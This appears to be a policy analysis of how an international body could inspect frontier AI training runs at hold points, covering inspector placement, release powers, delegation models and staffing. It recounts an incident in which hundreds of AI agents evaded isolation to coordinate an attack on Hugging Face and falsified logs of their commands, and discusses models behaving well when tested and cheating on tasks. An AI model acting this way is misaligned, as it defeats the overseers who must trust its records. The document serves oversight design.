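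| Residence around hold points | Immediate, after some weeks of preparation | Sensitive records and staff, but less knowledge of the company's habits | More people may learn secrets as teams change, though each has access for less time |
| On call nearby | Perhaps an hour's travel, then time to catch up | Sensitive records after arrival, and few informal contacts | Access is brief, but accounts must be ready in advance |
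| Remote desk | Many readers can start as soon as records arrive | Only what the developer can send or show by video | A permanent data link gives attackers another target |

Security does not clearly favour any of the four. A resident might steal secrets or carry an infected computer into the building. A remote desk adds a connection to the outside world, and Wills warns that hackers could target supervisors because they have access to company information. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools will let companies prove things about their models without exposing secrets. Such tools would help the remote desk most.

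Visits are hard to avoid when the developer's own security is in doubt. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four approaches for the United States. In the strictest, officials would inspect the company in person, try to break into its systems and receive quarterly risk reports. Quarterly reporting suits security standards, which change slowly, but would add little new information during a 12-hour hold.

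Travel time is the lesser weakness of the on-call arrangement, because the timing of a hold is roughly known in advance and an inspector can arrive the day before. Hardware failures may still delay the run, so someone should be within easy reach for several days. The greater weakness is that an on-call inspector arrives at 03:00 without having followed the run.

For now, the best default seems to be to have an inspector on site around hold points, supported by a remote desk. On the Saturday, the inspector would watch the engineers load the checkpoint onto the body's own machines. The ten analysts could finish reading whatever the developer had released by 04:40, while the inspector read the rest and began phoning engineers. If the connection to headquarters failed, the inspector could keep collecting evidence, but the body would need a rule for what to do if the connection was still down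 at 14:00.

This arrangement makes less sense if holds are frequent. If holds come every four weeks and inspectors arrive three weeks before each one, the inspectors are away for only a week at a time, and the body might as well station them permanently. Inspectors who appear only before a hold may also see the company behaving better than usual. Full residence avoids both problems but takes more people.

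Once staff at a neutral data centre can confirm which model they are testing, the body could move more of the overnight work off site. Inspectors would still have reason to visit the developer between holds, mainly to talk to the people who work there.

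## Should a resident inspector be able to release a hold, or only extend it?

A resident inspector should probably be able to extend a hold alone for a limited time, but release one only when the model has clearly passed tests agreed in advance. Inspectors in several industries already stop work on their own authority, and some can let it start again. But they usually allow a restart after checking a repair, which is easier than judging what a more capable model might do.

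### Inspectors who can stop work alone

American mine inspectors have a particularly strong power to stop work. Govinfo's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions* reprints section 107(a) of the Mine Act, which requires an inspector who finds an imminent danger to determine the affected area and order everyone out except a few people, such as those who must go in to remove the danger. A hold on a training run would need a similar exemption for engineers testing the checkpoint. The mine order lasts until an authorized representative of the Secretary of Labor determines that the danger and its causes are gone. Inspectors are authorized representatives, so the inspector who closed the area can also reopen it.

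*Title 30, §817* lets a mining company ask for a review within 30 days, but neither the reviewing commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. Knife River, a mining company, challenged an order about an earth-moving machine with defective brakes. The parties argued before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission about whether the inspector had reasonably believed that the brakes were an imminent danger. Reasonable belief is easier to show than actual danger, so inspectors can act before they have all the facts.

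At American slaughterhouses, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) can stop a production line. eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999), a set of federal regulations, lists the grounds, which include insanitary conditions, contaminated meat and inhumane handling. An inspector may also stop a line when conditions make it impossible to tell whether the meat is contaminated. The inspector must immediately tell the company why, and the company can appeal to the inspector's supervisor. These rules don't specify who restarts the line, but under another federal rule, only an FSIS employee may remove the tag from equipment that an inspector has rejected.

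FSIS can also withhold the mark of inspection, which most meat needs before a company can sell it. Allowing the mark is a kind of release, and inspectors at the plant do it many times a day. For more serious problems, FSIS can stop assigning inspectors to a plant, which in effect closes it. The agency may then let the plant operate on agreed conditions. The head of the agency must file a formal complaint to end inspection permanently.

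In Britain, inspectors can serve a prohibition notice under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The notice usually takes effect at once and stops an activity until the company has dealt with the risk, according to the law firm Gateley's *Served with a Prohibition Notice*. The company can resume without the inspector's agreement, but it commits an offence if it hasn't fixed the problem.

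| Restriction | Who imposes it? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent-danger order at a US mine | One inspector | An inspector or another authorized representative finds that the danger is gone |
| Stopped line at a US meat plant | One inspector | The rules of practice don't say who restarts it; a supervisor can overrule the inspector on appeal |
| Withheld mark of inspection | FSIS | FSIS allows the mark again |
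| British prohibition notice | One inspector | The company fixes the problem, or a tribunal cancels the notice |

A mine inspector who reopens an area can usually check something specific, such as whether gas has cleared or a mechanic has repaired the brakes. A planned hold point in AI training isn't prompted by a known fault, so whoever releases the run has to judge that nothing serious is wrong, which is harder to establish.

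Meat inspectors can stop a line when they can't tell whether the product is safe, which is closer to the power an AI inspector would need. This precedent supports letting a resident extend a hold because evidence is missing, even if nobody has found a problem.

### How Britain's nuclear regulator delegates releases

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has hold points more like those an AI body would use. The site licence it granted for Sizewell C, a nuclear plant in Suffolk, didn't permit nuclear construction to begin. The company needed ONR's permission for that and for later key stages, according to BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*.

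Some of ONR's hold points rest on powers in the site licence, and only a formal Consent can release them. Others come from a company's own procedures, in which it agrees to wait for ONR. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains that this second kind has no basis in statute, but that ONR considers using its legal powers if a company ignores one. ONR often releases these holds with a formal letter called an Agreement, though an e-mail or the minutes of a meeting can be enough for less important work.

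The rank of the official who can release a hold depends on the type of release. Under ONR's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025), the Senior Director of Regulation can grant Consents and can delegate that power to other directors of regulation. Superintending inspectors, who manage groups of inspectors, can issue Agreements and release the hold points in companies' procedures, within their area of competence. The inspector leading the work gathers the evidence and drafts the decision, but a superintending inspector normally has to accept it. Before ONR issues a formal release, another inspector must check that the document is correct.

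Senior officials remain accountable for the powers they delegate and can take them back, but ONR's non-executive board members take no part in decisions about particular sites. An international body might want a similar separation, because its central board would probably include governments whose companies compete with the developer.

Superintending inspectors can also issue Consents during a nuclear emergency. That makes sense where safety may depend on acting quickly, but a training run on hold can be resumed later from a saved checkpoint.

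ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for permission, so an AI body couldn't fit the whole procedure into a 12-hour hold.

### When delegation pays

Economists have a simple model of how much discretion to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) uses this kind of model to compare delegating a decision with asking for advice, and concludes that delegation is better when the conflict of interest is small relative to the uncertainty.

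The model has an uninformed principal, here the international body, and an informed agent, here the inspector. They have to choose how far a training run may go before it next stops, from 0 (no further training) to 1 (the next planned hold point). Call the best distance x. The body knows only that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The inspector knows x exactly but prefers x + b, where b is the inspector's bias. If b is positive, the inspector wants the run to go a little too far, perhaps to stay on good terms with the developer.

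The body's loss is the square of the error, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad:

Loss = (distance allowed − x)²

If the body leaves the decision to the inspector, the inspector chooses x + b and the loss is always b². If the body decides without any information, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Averaging (1/2 − x)² over all values of x gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is therefore better if b is less than the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

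When b = 0.1, delegation produces a loss of 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from deciding without the inspector's information. The loss rises to 0.09 when b = 0.3, and the body would then do slightly better to ignore the inspector.

The body could also keep the decision and ask for advice, but a biased inspector has a reason to exaggerate. With b = 0.1, the body can rely only on a report of whether x is above or below 0.3. It would allow a distance of 0.65 if x is reported above 0.3 and 0.15 if below. If x is exactly 0.3, the inspector wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the inspector gains nothing by lying. The average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from delegation. With b = 0.3, the body can't believe even this report.

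A cap on the inspector's choice does better than any of these:

| Inspector's bias | Inspector decides freely | Body decides alone | Body decides after advice | Inspector decides up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.009, with a cap of 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.054, with a cap of 0.7 |

The cap still lets the inspector use what they know when x is low, but keeps them from going as far as they would like when x is high. It hardly matters for an inspector with little bias, but at b = 0.3 delegation is the worst choice without the cap and the best with it.

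The body may have no idea how likely each value of x is, especially with a new kind of model. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by judging each rule on its worst result. If the body chooses 1/2, its worst loss is 1/4, when x is 0 or 1. Free delegation is therefore better than choosing 1/2 up to b = 0.5.

The best rule found always offers the agent one low default. It may also offer a range of higher choices, but none just above the default. An inspector who wanted slightly more than the default would have to settle for the default, and would choose a higher option only when there was a strong case for it. The rule reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias b is 0.5, but only from 0.09 to 0.08 when b is 0.3. The same rule is still best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

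The rule's range of higher choices has to vary at random, which is impractical because few governments would let a lottery set an inspector's powers. The gap is easier to imagine in practice. An inspector might be allowed to release a run for one day or until the next planned hold point, but not for some convenient period in between.

### When going too far is much worse

In the model so far, stopping too early and going too far are equally bad, but in AI training going too far could do lasting harm. An earlier version of Dessein's paper, *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2000), noted that the value of delegation also depends on how risk-averse the principal is.

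Suppose that going too far is K times as bad as stopping short by the same distance. An inspector with a positive bias always goes too far, so delegation costs K × b². A body deciding alone would become more cautious:

Best distance = 1 / (1 + √K)

Average loss = K / (3 × (1 + √K)²)

If K is 1, these give the earlier answers of 1/2 and 1/12. If K is 10, the loss is still smaller with an inspector whose b is 0.1 (0.10) than with the uninformed body deciding alone (0.19). But if K is 1,000, the loss is 10 with delegation and about 0.31 without it, so the body would do better to ignore the inspector and allow only 3 percent of the planned distance.

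This is unfair to inspectors, because b stays at 0.1 however terrible the consequences. An inspector who understood the danger would presumably leave a wider margin. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, use a model that allows for this and is also closer to a hold point. A project is either good or bad, and the only choices are to accept or reject it. Applied to a training run, their model implies that the inspector will release it if the chance of danger is no higher than:

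(G + b) / (G + b + L)

Here G is the benefit of releasing a safe run, L is the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and b is the extra value the inspector gets from releasing a safe run. If G is 1 and L is 1,000, an unbiased official would accept up to a 1 in 1,001 chance of danger. An inspector with b = 1, who values a safe release twice as much, would accept up to 1 in 501. The biased inspector would accept about twice the risk but would still need strong evidence that the run is safe.

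A biased inspector who correctly estimates the danger may be less of a problem than an honest one who misjudges it. If an inspector thinks the chance of danger is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, a strict standard won't help.

Garfagnini and colleagues also found that, for a yes-or-no decision, delegating is never better than asking for advice. A principal with no other information would follow the agent's recommendation anyway if the agent's bias is small, and can ignore it if the bias is large. A principal with its own information does better by combining it with the agent's advice. An AI body would have information from its remote desk and from other developers' runs, so this result counts against letting a resident inspector release a run alone. The model leaves out the time it takes to get advice, but a phone call to headquarters would use up little of a 12-hour hold.

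### Would two signatures be safer?

The body could require two people to approve each release. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly release 10 percent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly hold 10 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous checkpoint 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But both will approve a safe checkpoint 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the body would wrongly hold 19 percent of safe checkpoints.

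Compared with a single reviewer, requiring a second signature prevents nine wrongful releases for every 100 dangerous checkpoints and adds nine wrongful holds for every 100 safe ones. Suppose 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous and a wrongful hold lasts until Monday morning and costs $8.6 million, as in the Saturday case. The second signature then adds 99 wrongful holds for each wrongful release it prevents, so it is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous checkpoint does more than 99 × $8.6 million, or about $850 million, of harm. That threshold seems low for the kind of accident hold points are meant to prevent.

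However, two reviewers may make the same mistakes, for example because they both rely on a doctored log or a badly designed test. If r is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both approve a dangerous checkpoint is:

0.01 + 0.09 × r

| Correlation between mistakes | Dangerous checkpoints released | Safe checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

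If two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. This could easily happen if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, because every reviewer who reads the results would see the same false evidence.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. Garfagnini and colleagues found that when acceptance has to be unanimous, a biased agent can be less cautious, because nothing happens unless the principal also agrees. If two independent reviewers each carelessly approved 32 percent of dangerous checkpoints, both would approve about 10 percent (0.32 × 0.32), which is no safer than one careful reviewer who approves 10 percent.

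When a decision is unusually important or contentious, ONR tries to avoid "group-think" by keeping reviewers' opinions separate. The official responsible sends the draft decision to consultees, typically another superintending inspector and an independent inspector. Each says in writing whether they support it, normally within five working days, and they may not confer until everyone has replied. AI reviewers could follow the same rule and finish within an hour, though keeping their opinions separate wouldn't help if they all read the same flawed report.

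To make shared mistakes less likely, the remote desk could rerun some of the tests with its own software before seeing the resident's opinion. Dividing the work would be more efficient, with the resident confirming that the evaluators tested the right checkpoint and the remote reviewer judging the results. But then nobody would check either answer twice, so the 1 percent figure would no longer apply.

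Requiring a second signature gives headquarters a veto. In Dessein's model, keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Garfagnini and colleagues cite later work in which a veto can help even when the agent's bias is small, because it discourages poor proposals. For AI, the arithmetic above seems a better guide than either result, because the main reason for a veto is to catch mistakes.

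### A limited delegation

A workable compromise would give the inspector three powers:

1. Release the run if it meets every criterion the body set in advance, and a reviewer at the remote desk independently agrees.
2. Extend the hold for up to 24 hours on suspicion, or because a required test has not finished. The inspector needs nobody's agreement but must give written reasons, and can do this only once at each hold point.
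3. Refer everything else to a senior official on duty, including requests to change a test, excuse a failure or extend the hold further.

The 24 hours are a guess, but they would allow time to repeat a short test and find the people who ran it. An unjustified extension would cost the developer in the Saturday case up to $4.8 million. That is a lot of money, but the damage an overcautious inspector can do is limited.

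The release criteria have to be specific enough for two people to apply them the same way. A limit of 1 percent was too vague on that Saturday. The body could instead require 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, with ambiguous cases counting as failures. In 2,000 trials, this would allow at most 12 failures. In 200 trials, even zero failures would not be enough, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent would have a 13 percent chance of having none.

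This is hard on developers because the larger test can fail models that are within the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass about 80 percent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.8 percent would pass only about 20 percent of the time. The senior official would have to decide the cases that don't pass, either by considering other evidence or by ordering an even larger test.

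A developer could train a model to pass the known tests without making it any safer. The inspector's power to extend the hold gives some protection against this. Suppose the model meets every criterion, but an engineer mentions that the team ran the test five times and reported only the best result. The inspector could keep the run on hold while someone retrieved the other four results.

Criteria this strict leave the inspector little discretion over releases, and software could easily check whether the count has reached 12. The inspector's job is to confirm that the numbers are real and that nobody has left anything out.

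Headquarters could also keep every release decision for itself. If five developers each had a hold every four weeks, it would make about 65 decisions a year, few enough for a small group of senior officials. This would be simpler and give the developer less reason to pressure the inspector. But officials who see one clear pass after another may stop reading the evidence carefully. Under the limited delegation, they would see mainly the difficult cases.

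ONR publishes its scheme of delegation so that outsiders can see who may decide what. An AI body could do the same and regularly check a sample of its inspectors' releases. If an inspector had approved runs that didn't meet the criteria, the body could withdraw that inspector's power to release holds without removing them from the site.

### What happens if nobody decides in time

Even officials with clear powers may miss the deadline. The NRC has used both possible defaults when it doesn't respond in time. A plant at its licence limit gets no waiver, but at Vermont Yankee the company could raise power.

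If an AI training run can resume when nobody objects by a deadline, the developer benefits from delay. It could deliver the test records close to the deadline, bury the important ones among thousands of others, or schedule runs to reach their hold points on holiday weekends. An inspector who wanted to help the developer could let the deadline pass without signing a release. The host state could also help by keeping its officials away from a meeting that required them.

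If the run stays on hold until headquarters responds, the developer's rivals benefit from delay. Each hour costs the developer $200,000 and the body nothing. A state whose own companies had fallen behind could keep asking for more analysis. Officials could put off a decision because the public would be more likely to blame them for an accident than for idle chips. Someone could also prolong the hold by cutting the connection to headquarters.

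On balance, staying on hold is the safer default. Clear passes take little time to approve, so the cases still undecided at 14:00 will tend to have ambiguous results or missing evidence, and those cases are more likely to involve a dangerous model. The harm from a needless hold also builds up hour by hour, which gives people time to correct the mistake.

Under this default, the run stays stopped even if the inspector doesn't extend the hold. But an extension blocks a release that the criteria would otherwise allow, and the inspector has to explain why.

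The body would need rules to prevent it from delaying runs through neglect. The 12 hours could begin once the developer had delivered everything on an agreed list. The remote desk would have one hour to report anything missing, so that it couldn't raise a missing file just before the deadline. An undecided case could pass automatically to a more senior official at the deadline, and to the central board after another 72 hours. The body could also publish how often each office missed its deadlines.

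For minor hold points, ONR can use a quicker process in which it tells a company that it intends to take no formal action, and the company may then proceed. An AI body could send a similar message when early results showed that a model had hardly changed. Someone would still have to make that judgment and sign it, which would not be required if silence counted as permission.

### The Saturday case under these rules

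The ambiguous case now counts as a failure, but 200 trials are too few to justify a release either way. The inspector asks for the larger test, and the results arrive at noon.

Reading all 2,000 trials at two minutes each would take ten analysts 6 hours and 40 minutes, well past the deadline. They would have to use software to flag suspicious trials, then read only those and a random sample of the rest. The body would need to have tested that software beforehand.

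What happens next depends on the results:

| Situation at noon | What the inspector may do | The run at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 failures in 2,000 (0.45%) | Release it, if the remote desk agrees | Training again |
| 9 failures, but the team left out some trials | Extend the hold for up to 24 hours | On hold |
| 9 failures, but the connection to headquarters is down | Keep trying to reach the second reviewer | On hold, unless the connection returns in time |
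| 15 failures (0.75%) | Refer it to the senior official | On hold, unless the official releases it |
| 22 failures (1.1%) | Refer it to the senior official | Almost certainly on hold |
| The test is still running | Extend the hold for up to 24 hours | On hold |

With 15 failures, the model's measured rate is below 1 percent, but the test does not give enough confidence that the true rate is also below 1 percent. The official could release the run only to a nearer hold point, or ask for another 2,000 trials, which would take two more hours now that the test is on the idle chips. Suppose the second batch has 13 failures. The total is then 28 in 4,000, which would have met the criterion if the body had planned a test of that size from the start. But a second chance makes a dangerous model more likely to pass by luck, so the body should also decide beforehand when a developer may repeat a test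 and how to count the results.

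## How many inspectors would be needed, and with what skills?

An international body overseeing five frontier developers would need about 50 inspectors, analysts and senior officials, fewer than half of them at the developers' sites. This would be a small organisation, since the NRC has three times that many people working as resident inspectors alone. But few people can judge a frontier model, and those who can would depend on AI to read most of the records.

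### Covering every hour of the year

A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year: 260 weekdays, minus some 47 for leave, public holidays, sickness and training, at eight hours a day. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes:

8,760 / 1,700 ≈ 5.15 people

During a hold, an inspector would want a colleague, so that one could watch engineers copy the checkpoint while the other questioned staff. Two people on duty at each of five sites makes ten posts, which take about 52 people to fill.

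The number of sites depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The assessment of internal models in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covered four companies. Six signed the White House accord, though one, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. METR's *Updates* lists eight that had published safety policies by February 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of these lists includes a Chinese company, so a body with worldwide reach might have a dozen sites.

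| Developers | Two inspectors on duty at all hours | Four inspectors per site, taking turns on call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 16 |
| 5 | 52 | 20 |
| 6 | 62 | 24 |
| 8 | 83 | 32 |
| 12 | 124 | 48 |

On-call cover is much cheaper than round-the-clock teams, and it makes sense because runs are rarely on hold and inspectors would have nothing to decide on most night shifts. If five developers each had a 12-hour hold every four weeks, the holds would total 780 hours a year, less than 2 percent of the 43,800 hours that round-the-clock teams would cover.

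Keeping two inspectors on duty during office hours would take only about 2.4 people per site, but each would be on call every second or third week, and one illness would disrupt the rota. With four inspectors, each would be on call one week in four. Four could also cover a hold that was extended from the planned 12 hours to 36. Keeping two on duty throughout would mean 18 hours of work each, which is tiring but probably manageable if it happens rarely.

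Watching the data centres would require few extra staff. If each developer used four data centres and a technician visited each one for every hold, the work would take about 3,100 hours a year plus travel, or roughly two full-time jobs.

### Staffing the remote desk

In the Saturday case, ten analysts at headquarters read the test records. Keeping ten on duty at all hours would take another 52 people. The body could instead keep two on watch and schedule eight specialists to join them for each hold, since it would know roughly when holds were coming.

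| Role | Cover for five developers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | Four at each developer, taking turns on call | 20 |
| Watch analysts | Two on duty at all hours | 11 |
| Specialists | Eight for each hold | 16 |
| Senior officials | One always on call | 4 |
| Total | | 51 |

A pool of 16 specialists would let the body handle two holds at once. If holds occurred at random times, about one in seven would overlap with a hold at another developer. Each specialist would work on about 32 holds a year, many of them at night or on weekends, and could spend the rest of their time reviewing safety cases and preparing tests.

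These figures assume one hold per developer every four weeks. Twice as many holds would double the specialists' night work, but the number of watch analysts could stay at 11.

### How other inspectorates are staffed

NRC residents do not provide round-the-clock cover. Two residents working 1,700 hours a year each could cover at most 39 percent of the year, and only if they were never on site together. The NRC says they mostly keep normal working hours, with some inspections at night and on weekends. The number of residents is also a poor measure of how much inspection takes place, since the NRC is keeping two at each plant despite its recent cuts.

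The Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each company, or 120 to 160 people in all. The plan above gives each AI developer about ten, with four inspectors on site and the equivalent of about six full-time staff at headquarters. Covering five developers at the Federal Reserve's level would take 75 to 100 people. A frontier developer has fewer lines of business than a giant bank, but its main product changes faster, so it is hard to say which needs the larger team.

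The IAEA has a formula for this, though it sets a ceiling rather than a minimum. INFCIRC/153, the document behind its standard safeguards agreement, limits routine inspection in paragraph 80 so that inspectors do not burden a plant more than necessary. For a plant that handles plutonium, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the limit is:

Maximum inspection days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock of nuclear material or the amount it processes in a year, whichever is larger. The IAEA measures it in effective kilograms, which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. An inspection day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours.

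Rokkasho's design capacity is about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The square root of 8,000 is about 89.4, so the limit is about 2,680 inspection days. Keeping one inspector on site at all hours would use 1,095 eight-hour days a year, so the formula allows between two and three inspectors around the clock. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, using the full limit would take about 13 employees, slightly more than a two-person post at an AI developer would need.

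The formula would limit a plant with 100 kg to 300 days, but the document sets a minimum ceiling of 450 days for small plants. A power reactor's ceiling is only 50 days, partly because inspectors can count fuel assemblies instead of measuring loose material.

Inspection time rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, so a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as much inspection. An AI body could use a similar formula for computing power, giving a cluster of 400,000 chips twice the inspection time of one with 100,000. But a short run of reinforcement learning can teach a model dangerous skills with relatively little computing, so a body using this formula could send inspectors to the wrong place. The number of hold points and the difficulty of the last few decisions would probably be better guides.

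### What three people managed in six days

The July attack on Hugging Face took place during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what had happened.

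OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first they had about 285 transcripts, records of what single agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

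Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). If they averaged 5 million tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours for each transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 190 people a full year.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI eventually let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in theory to get through 1,300 transcripts of that length in about 16 minutes. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

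The AI agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check thoroughly. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

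The investigators also had reason to distrust the model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, because copies of it made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied.

Some of the records were false as well. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The known cases were small and obvious, but subtler ones may have gone undetected.

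Despite all this, three outsiders worked out how the agents had organised themselves and why they had attacked, and published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after starting. They believe they could not have worked that fast without AI. According to METR's proposal, as reported by The Decoder, a wider investigation covering how training had produced the behavior and whether the planned repairs would work could take weeks or months.

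No realistic increase in staff would fit an investigation like this into a 12-hour hold. The Saturday timetable assumed that an analyst could read a trial in two minutes. If the trials had been long agent runs, ten analysts could not have read 200 of them before 14:00. When an inspector finds something this complicated during a hold, they should extend the hold and pass the case to a separate team.

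### Can six people oversee a frontier laboratory?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks METR's six people at Anthropic are too few. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he argues that they will receive as much material as an employee does and will spend most of their time keeping up with it while also designing their own tests. He has seen small audit teams find real problems in the areas they reached, but he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

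Krell is right that six people will leave most of the company's work unread. But an inspector does not have to read everything to learn something about all of it. If inspectors choose records at random, the chance of picking at least one bad record is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − share of bad records)^(number sampled)

If 7 percent of records are false, a sample of 42 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. Falsifying any record is also risky for a developer that doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose. But if only one record in 1,300 is false, the same sample has about a 3 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better at finding common problems than rare ones, which is a serious limitation because the failure that matters most in a frontier model could be rare.

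It also works better with short records. Reviewing 42 trials takes less than an hour and a half at two minutes each, but 42 long transcripts at 250 hours each would keep one person busy for six years. Inspectors would have to sample passages from the long transcripts and could easily miss a deception spread across several passages.

Wijk and colleagues used sampling to check how complete their dataset was. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one in the agents' transcripts. From this they judged that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity. A resident inspector could use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over nearly all its test records.

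A remote desk can provide more readers, but it would probably use AI for most of the reading too. Before relying on the AI, the analysts should measure how often it misses violations. They could hide 50 known violations among ordinary records and count how many it finds. If it finds all 50, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 percent of violations like those. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, particularly if a model is trying to hide them.

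Such errors could change a decision. The release criterion proposed earlier allowed at most 12 failures in 2,000 trials. If a model failed 13 times and the software missed one failure in ten, the analysts would see about 12, and the model would pass. The body should therefore account for the software's error rate when it sets the limit. It should also avoid using the model under inspection, or a closely related one, to read the evidence. A model from another company would be better if it ran on the body's own chips, where that company couldn't see the developer's secrets.

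With this support, six people could plausibly confirm that a developer had run the agreed tests on the right checkpoint and reported all the results. Krell's objection applies much more strongly to a claim that they oversee the whole laboratory. When inspectors release a hold point, they should list the claims they checked, so that nobody takes the release as a general assurance that the company is safe.

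### What the team would have to know

A release decision draws on at least five kinds of expertise.

Someone has to understand how to design evaluations. They need enough statistics to recognize that 200 trials are too few, and they need to know how a test can influence the behavior it measures. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. An evaluator who knew this beforehand could have asked what the agents would do when they got stuck.

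Inspectors also need to know how training infrastructure works. The agents in the July attack were in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs, but they installed software from the same store and used the store to leave each other messages. An engineer who had built such systems would be more likely than a statistician reading test scores to ask whether the sandboxes shared a software store.

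Security expertise overlaps with this, but a security specialist assumes from the start that an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself is trying to deceive the inspectors. After the July attack, inspectors can't assume that a log shows the commands an agent actually ran.

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. They might find signs that the model recognised a test and behaved better because of it, which a transcript may not show. Their methods are still too immature to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a hold point, but they provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

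Finally, someone has to judge the safety case as a whole. Even if each test is sound, the argument can be incomplete, for example because nobody tested the model with the tools it will have next month. Judging the whole case takes experience with arguments about risk, and people from aviation or nuclear safety may be better at it than machine-learning researchers.

Few people have all five skills. The four inspectors at each site could be two who know evaluations and two who know infrastructure and security, with one of each on duty during a hold. Interpretability and safety-case specialists could work at headquarters and serve every developer, travelling to a site when they need access to the weights.

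### Training and recruiting them

The NRC trains its residents in three stages, set out in the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025):

1. In a few weeks at the fundamental level, recruits learn to enter a plant safely, deal with its staff, recognise an allegation and respond to an emergency.
2. The basic level takes several months and covers plant design, regulation and inspection. It ends when the recruit's branch chief assesses whether they are ready for a site. Only then can the NRC assign them as a resident, at first to do limited inspections under supervision.
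3. At the apprentice level, they learn to work independently. A panel of current or former inspectors then gives them a practical assessment, with situations that may involve allegations or an inspector's conduct.

An AI body could copy most of this, including the practical assessment. It might give a candidate the Saturday case with a doctored log and see whether they notice the tampering. But the NRC requires refresher training on a resident's reactor type only every three years. That interval would be far too long in AI, where developers may change their training methods between one hold point and the next.

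Hiring takes time too. The NRC's process averages 148 days, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. If an AI body took as long and then trained recruits for six months, it would need about 11 months to fill an empty post. If one in five of its 51 people left each year, about nine posts would be empty at any time unless it recruited replacements before people left. The NRC tracks the days on which a resident's post has no permanent inspector, and an AI body should probably do the same.

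Even an established inspectorate can have trouble filling these jobs. The NRC offers residents a special pay scale and incentives to move and to stay. Its commissioners still cited difficulty staffing the programme in September 2025, when they raised the limit on a resident's time at one plant from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) also told the agency to accept applicants from the physical sciences as well as engineering, and to count equivalent experience. An AI body might persuade people to move more easily, because many developers have offices in large cities.

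An AI inspectorate would have a smaller pool to recruit from than the NRC, which can hire people who ran reactors in the US Navy or worked at power plants. The evaluation of AI agents is still a young field. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues call for evaluators from more disciplines and warn that rising costs could limit who takes part. On one benchmark, testing several of the agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not including engineers' time. Hiring from the developers would be the quickest way to find experienced people, but it would create conflicts of interest.

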